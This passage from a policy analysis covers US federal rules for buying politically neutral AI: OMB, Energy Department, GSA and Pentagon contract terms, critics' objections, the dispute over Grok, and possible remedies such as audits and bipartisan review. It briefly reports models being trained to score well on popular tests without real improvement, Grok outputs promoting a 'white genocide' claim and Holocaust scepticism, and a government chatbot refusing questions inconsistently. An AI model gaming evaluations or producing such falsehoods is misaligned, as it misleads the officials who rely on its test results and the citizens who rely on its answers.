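None of the four has to include a test for political bias, but an agency may request bias tests if it thinks the planned use calls for them. It may also ask for details of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and features that make the model cite its sources. OMB suggests that agencies may need more information about chatbots the public will use, and that neutrality matters less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

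Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must give staff a way to report offending answers. Contracts should make the key requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It sets no expiry date for the order, which could remain in force longer.

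These rules bind only federal agencies, and they mainly concern LLMs. They would not cover Nevada's unemployment appeals tool, which a state agency bought, or the risk scores in its food-aid programme.

### How the Energy Department applies the rules

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter sent to its contracting officers on May 8, contains a clause to put in AI contracts. The clause is stricter than OMB's minimum. Contractors must ensure that, by default, an AI system does not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. They must test it for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using matched pairs of prompts where feasible, and check every year that it still complies. They must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect its accuracy or neutrality.

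Suppose department staff notice an AI assistant regularly calling one party's energy plans "reforms" and the other's "giveaways". The department could send the contractor a written notice, and the contractor would have a fixed period to correct the problem at its own expense. If the contractor failed to do so, the department could withhold payment, suspend the feature, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or seek to terminate the contract.

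The contractor does the testing, but the government defines or approves the test questions. The contractor sends the department a summary of the results only on request, and the clause does not require either of them to publish anything. An energy official could therefore have good evidence that a chatbot is fair while its users have none.

The Department of Energy also excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. It said applying the policy to research was complicated and promised further guidance.

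### Softer language by the end of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has since moved towards asking vendors for weaker promises. Its June 2026 draft clause included the two principles, and vendors objected that they could not keep such promises for models they did not build. One industry coalition told GSA that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

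GSA's final clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. They have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

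The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer therefore can't avoid the clause through its standard customer agreement.

The Pentagon issued its own contract templates a day after the GSA clause took effect. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the official responsible describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase. A company selling the same model across government could therefore promise neutrality to the Energy Department, reasonable efforts towards objectivity under a GSA contract, and a standard between the two to the Army.

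### The case that neutral tools earn trust

The administration argues that people will trust government AI more if it does not take sides. The Department of Energy says the aim is to keep these systems neutral and nonpartisan, "thereby maintaining public trust and institutional credibility". This is a reasonable aim for any government, because taxpayers of both parties pay for a federal chatbot and most have no alternative if they think it favours the other side.

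There is some evidence for the argument. Americans trusted models' answers more when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had prompted the models to be neutral, but those respondents were judging answers they had just read. A contract clause can have that effect only if it changes the answers and people read them. Neither OMB nor the Energy Department cites any evidence that people trust a system more because they know a purchasing rule applies to it.

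Knowing about the rule could even reduce Democrats' trust. Its title uses a conservative term of abuse, and the only example of "ideological dogma" in the passage that Harper quotes is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). OMB left that example out and gave its memorandum a title about public trust. Whether people think the rule protects everyone or just Republicans might therefore depend on whether they read only the memorandum or heard Trump announce the rule. Cues from Republican politicians have already made Democrats see more bias in social media algorithms, so a Trump order against biased AI could make them more suspicious of the AI his administration buys.

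### Hickok's criticisms and the replies

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI safeguards, supports the aim of unbiased AI but thinks the rules are too weak to achieve it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects most strongly to letting vendors evaluate their own models. Vendors profit from good results and can train a model to do well on a popular test without making it better at anything else. M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation, which an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI required.

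GSA has reserved the right to run its own tests, so the government no longer has to rely on vendors. This addresses the vendor's conflict of interest, but it would do little to reassure a Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration, because the tester would work for that administration. GSA also might not use its right to test.

Hickok's second criticism is that complaints usually go only to the vendor, which then decides whether to change anything. This is partly unfair to M-26-04, which also requires agencies to create their own reporting process, but that process is for agency staff. A citizen who gets a biased answer from a public chatbot may be able to complain only to the vendor, and OMB does not require anyone to publish complaints or their outcomes.

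The third criticism is that the memorandum asks agencies to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most major developers already had contracts. xAI's, at 42 cents per agency, began in September 2025 and lasts 18 months, so it could run on its original terms until March 2027, nine months before the memorandum expires. A defender could reasonably answer that a government can't simply rewrite agreements it has signed, and that OMB wants the new terms added before an agency extends a contract. But an agency that can't change a contract can still test the model and publish the results.

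Hickok interviewed more than 20 public purchasing professionals and reports that all of them wanted independent evaluation of AI before purchase. They may not be typical, but they would have to do the extra work, so their support is a partial answer to officials who might object that independent checks take too much time.

### The dispute over Grok

xAI's Grok has become the main test of whether the administration will enforce its own rules. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's, warned OMB that buying or using Grok violated the executive order. They cited its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

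Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee on AI that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truthful are "pretty harsh". In March 2026, Hickok wrote that the administration had imposed none. It was instead expanding the use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users. America.gov then launched in September with Grok as one of its two models.

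This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the examples are hard to reconcile with the order if agencies' version of Grok would repeat them. They are mainly failures of truth-seeking. A model that casts doubt on the Holocaust breaks that principle even if it treats Democrats and Republicans identically.

A political-bias audit could easily miss such failures. Grok 4 was one of the most even-handed models in Anthropic's audit. If a model gave an outrageous answer to one prompt in 1,000, its average score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, and a smaller test might miss the answer entirely. An agency would therefore have to look for a model's worst answers as well as measure its average performance.

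Outsiders can't check two possible defenses of the purchase: that the government uses a different version of Grok, with different instructions, or that xAI has since fixed the faults. They don't know what the government's version contains or how it performed in tests. In its public model card for Grok 4, xAI acknowledged political bias but said little about reducing it, and in the card for Grok 4.1 it did not mention bias. OMB set no minimum level of detail, so even a card like the one for Grok 4.1 might satisfy the rule.

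The decision to keep Grok could also affect trust in the rule. Democrats who think the order targets liberal answers will notice that the administration kept buying from Elon Musk, who is widely known to own Grok. They may be wrong about Grok's slant, since xAI's models seemed left-leaning in blind ratings, but few people will look up those ratings.

### Whether a partisan government should define neutrality

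GSA's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" depends on what officials consider ideological. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even words such as "objectivity" leave officials some room to pressure a vendor, though less than GSA's earlier drafts did. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

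Clearer wording would only partly solve this. A precise rule on how chatbots describe people living in the country without permission would have to specify "undocumented immigrants", "illegal aliens" or a term that neither party objects to. The power to suspend a model also passes to the next administration. A Republican who is happy for Trump's officials to suspend a model over its answers about diversity might be less happy when a Democratic president's officials suspend one over its answers about gender.

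Supporters of the rule can answer that every buyer decides what it wants. If the government said nothing about neutrality, unelected developers would decide instead. This is a good argument for having a rule, but not for making the officials who wrote it the only judges of whether a model complies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. She also noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order remained in force.

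### Seven remedies

People distrust government AI for different reasons, so a remedy that reassures one person may not reassure another. Each of the seven remedies below also requires people to believe someone.

| Remedy | Doubt it addresses | Whom people must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the developer | Who is behind the answers? | Hardly anyone, because contracts can confirm it |
| Publishing system instructions | Has someone told the AI to favour a side? | The agency, that the AI really runs on the published text |
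| Citing sources | Is this answer correct? | The source |
| Independent audit | Is the whole system slanted or unreliable? | The auditor |
| Oversight by both parties | Does the governing party control the system? | The reviewer from their own party |
| Several vendors | Does one company control the answers? | Whoever chooses which model answers |
| Human appeal | Will anyone correct a wrong decision? | The official who hears the appeal |

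Disclosing the developer's name is the easiest remedy to verify but probably the least effective at raising trust. Chen's experiment suggests that a name that reassures Republicans may put off Democrats. Agencies should still disclose the name, because citizens are entitled to know who supplies their government, and an agency could appear to have hidden the name if it comes out later in a news story.

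If America.gov had kept a public, dated record of its instructions, anyone could have seen whether they changed the day the site stopped answering questions about the 2020 election. The record would not have shown why someone changed them, or any slant that came from training. Slant from training matters because, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning that clearly made ChatGPT less persuasive was about its training data. Under M-26-04, agencies may ask vendors for system prompts but don't have to, and nothing requires them to make the prompts public.

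#### Sources and explanations

Links to sources let people check a single answer without trusting the developer. They work best when Republicans and Democrats both accept the source, as they might with a tax form, and less well when people distrust the government that published it. For example, someone who thinks officials covered up fraud in 2020 is unlikely to accept America.gov's link to a federal archive as proof that Biden won.

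The experiments by He and colleagues are more encouraging. Fact-checks based on the other side's outlets still persuaded people, although most people avoided them when they had a choice. Sources may therefore persuade people who are already reading an AI's answer, but may not persuade people to ask the AI in the first place.

General explanations of how an institution works may do less to restore trust, as Binder and colleagues found with the Federal Reserve. The Fed isn't an AI system, but the result suggests that a page about the design of an agency's chatbot may not win back people who dislike the president.

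The Energy Department also requires contractors to warn users about a system's limitations. Such a warning seems unlikely to make the system's advice much less persuasive, since a general warning of bias did not detectably reduce ChatGPT's persuasiveness.

#### What an audit certificate is worth

An audit can address the broader doubt that remains after someone checks a few links, but only for people who think the auditor would have reported bad results. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 50% chance that a Republican administration's chatbot favours Republicans. She expects the auditor to pass 90% of fair chatbots. If she thinks the auditor would also pass 20% of slanted ones, a pass should reduce her suspicion from 50% to 18%. If she thinks an auditor chosen by the administration would pass 80% of slanted ones, a pass should reduce it only to 47%.

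The outside audits that AI companies promised in September 2026 will not provide this kind of reassurance. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess their internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) does not list political neutrality among the subjects covered. An auditor could perhaps treat political bias as a question of alignment, but is not obliged to.

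The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord also does not define who may conduct an audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers might mistake the report for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose business relationships, explain their methods and state what they left out. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the advice is sound and applies equally to audits of political bias.

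Many Americans told AP-NORC that they would believe a nonpartisan source, but they may not agree on which auditors are nonpartisan. If Republicans regard an auditor as a liberal academic, or Democrats regard one as a friend of the industry, they might ignore that auditor's report even if it is accurate.

#### Reviewers from both parties

Oversight by both parties avoids the need for an auditor whom everyone trusts. If a Republican and a Democratic reviewer must both approve a chatbot, the Democrat in the example needs to trust only the Democratic reviewer. As long as she thinks the Democratic reviewer would approve 20% of chatbots slanted towards Republicans, joint approval should reduce her suspicion to about 18% or less, even if she thinks the Republican reviewer would approve anything. A Republican could reason the same way under a Democratic president.

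Requiring approval from both sides' reviewers lets either side block a good system. If their mistakes were independent, two careful reviewers who each pass 90% of fair chatbots would together approve 81% of them. If each instead rejected 40% of fair chatbots for political reasons, only 36% would get through. A partial solution is to make both reviewers publish their reasons but let the agency proceed without approval from both. Neither reviewer would then have a veto, and citizens could still see what their own side's reviewer found.

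This remedy might also reach people who never use the chatbot. Few would read an audit, but many might hear that a politician from their own party had examined the system and found it fair. Party cues can increase suspicion of algorithms and may also reduce it. But the arithmetic shows only what a sensible citizen should conclude, and real partisans might decide that their reviewer had betrayed them.

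#### More than one model

Using several vendors prevents any one company from controlling all the government's answers. America.gov uses two companies' models, which might have pleased both political parties but may also have contributed to its inconsistent refusals. Users didn't choose between the models, so they still had to trust whoever made that choice.

Letting people choose a model would solve that problem, but liberals and conservatives would probably pick different ones, and a public agency can't give them different accounts of the same benefit rule. An agency could make better use of several models internally, by comparing their answers and having a person examine any disagreement. But agreement would be weak evidence of neutrality, because models with the same slant will often agree.

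Models that anyone can download have a further advantage, because critics can test them without the vendor's permission. Will describes a July 2026 letter defending such models, in which more than 230 companies made a similar point about inspection. Many of these companies sell or rely on the models. An agency would still have to reveal which version and instructions it used, or critics would be testing a different system from the one citizens get.

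#### Appeals

A right of appeal to a human can help even people who still distrust the AI. A claimant who thinks a benefits system is biased can challenge a wrong decision without having to be persuaded that such decisions are rare. A right of appeal made systems more acceptable in the British study by Horvath and colleagues, but the study did not compare parties, so it is unclear whether appeals reassure supporters and opponents of the government equally.

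The federal rules let a user report a bad answer through a feedback inbox, but a report doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. The Energy Department's clause comes closer, because it requires contractors to treat AI output as advice and not as a replacement for human judgment in decisions with legal or significant effects. But a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary might repeat its mistakes. An appeal is most useful when the reviewer looks at the original file and has the time and authority to disagree.

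#### Comparing the remedies in one experiment

An experiment could show which of these measures appeal to both parties. Researchers could describe the same benefits chatbot to everyone and randomly add one of four facts: it was tested for political bias by the vendor, by the agency, or by an independent auditor, or it was approved by reviewers from both parties. They could then let people choose between using the chatbot and waiting to speak to an official.

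With about 3,100 people, split evenly between the parties, the researchers could compare any two facts and estimate the difference between the parties' responses to within about 10 percentage points. They should also repeat the experiment after the presidency changes hands, because a government's own test might reassure Republicans under Trump and Democrats under his successor.
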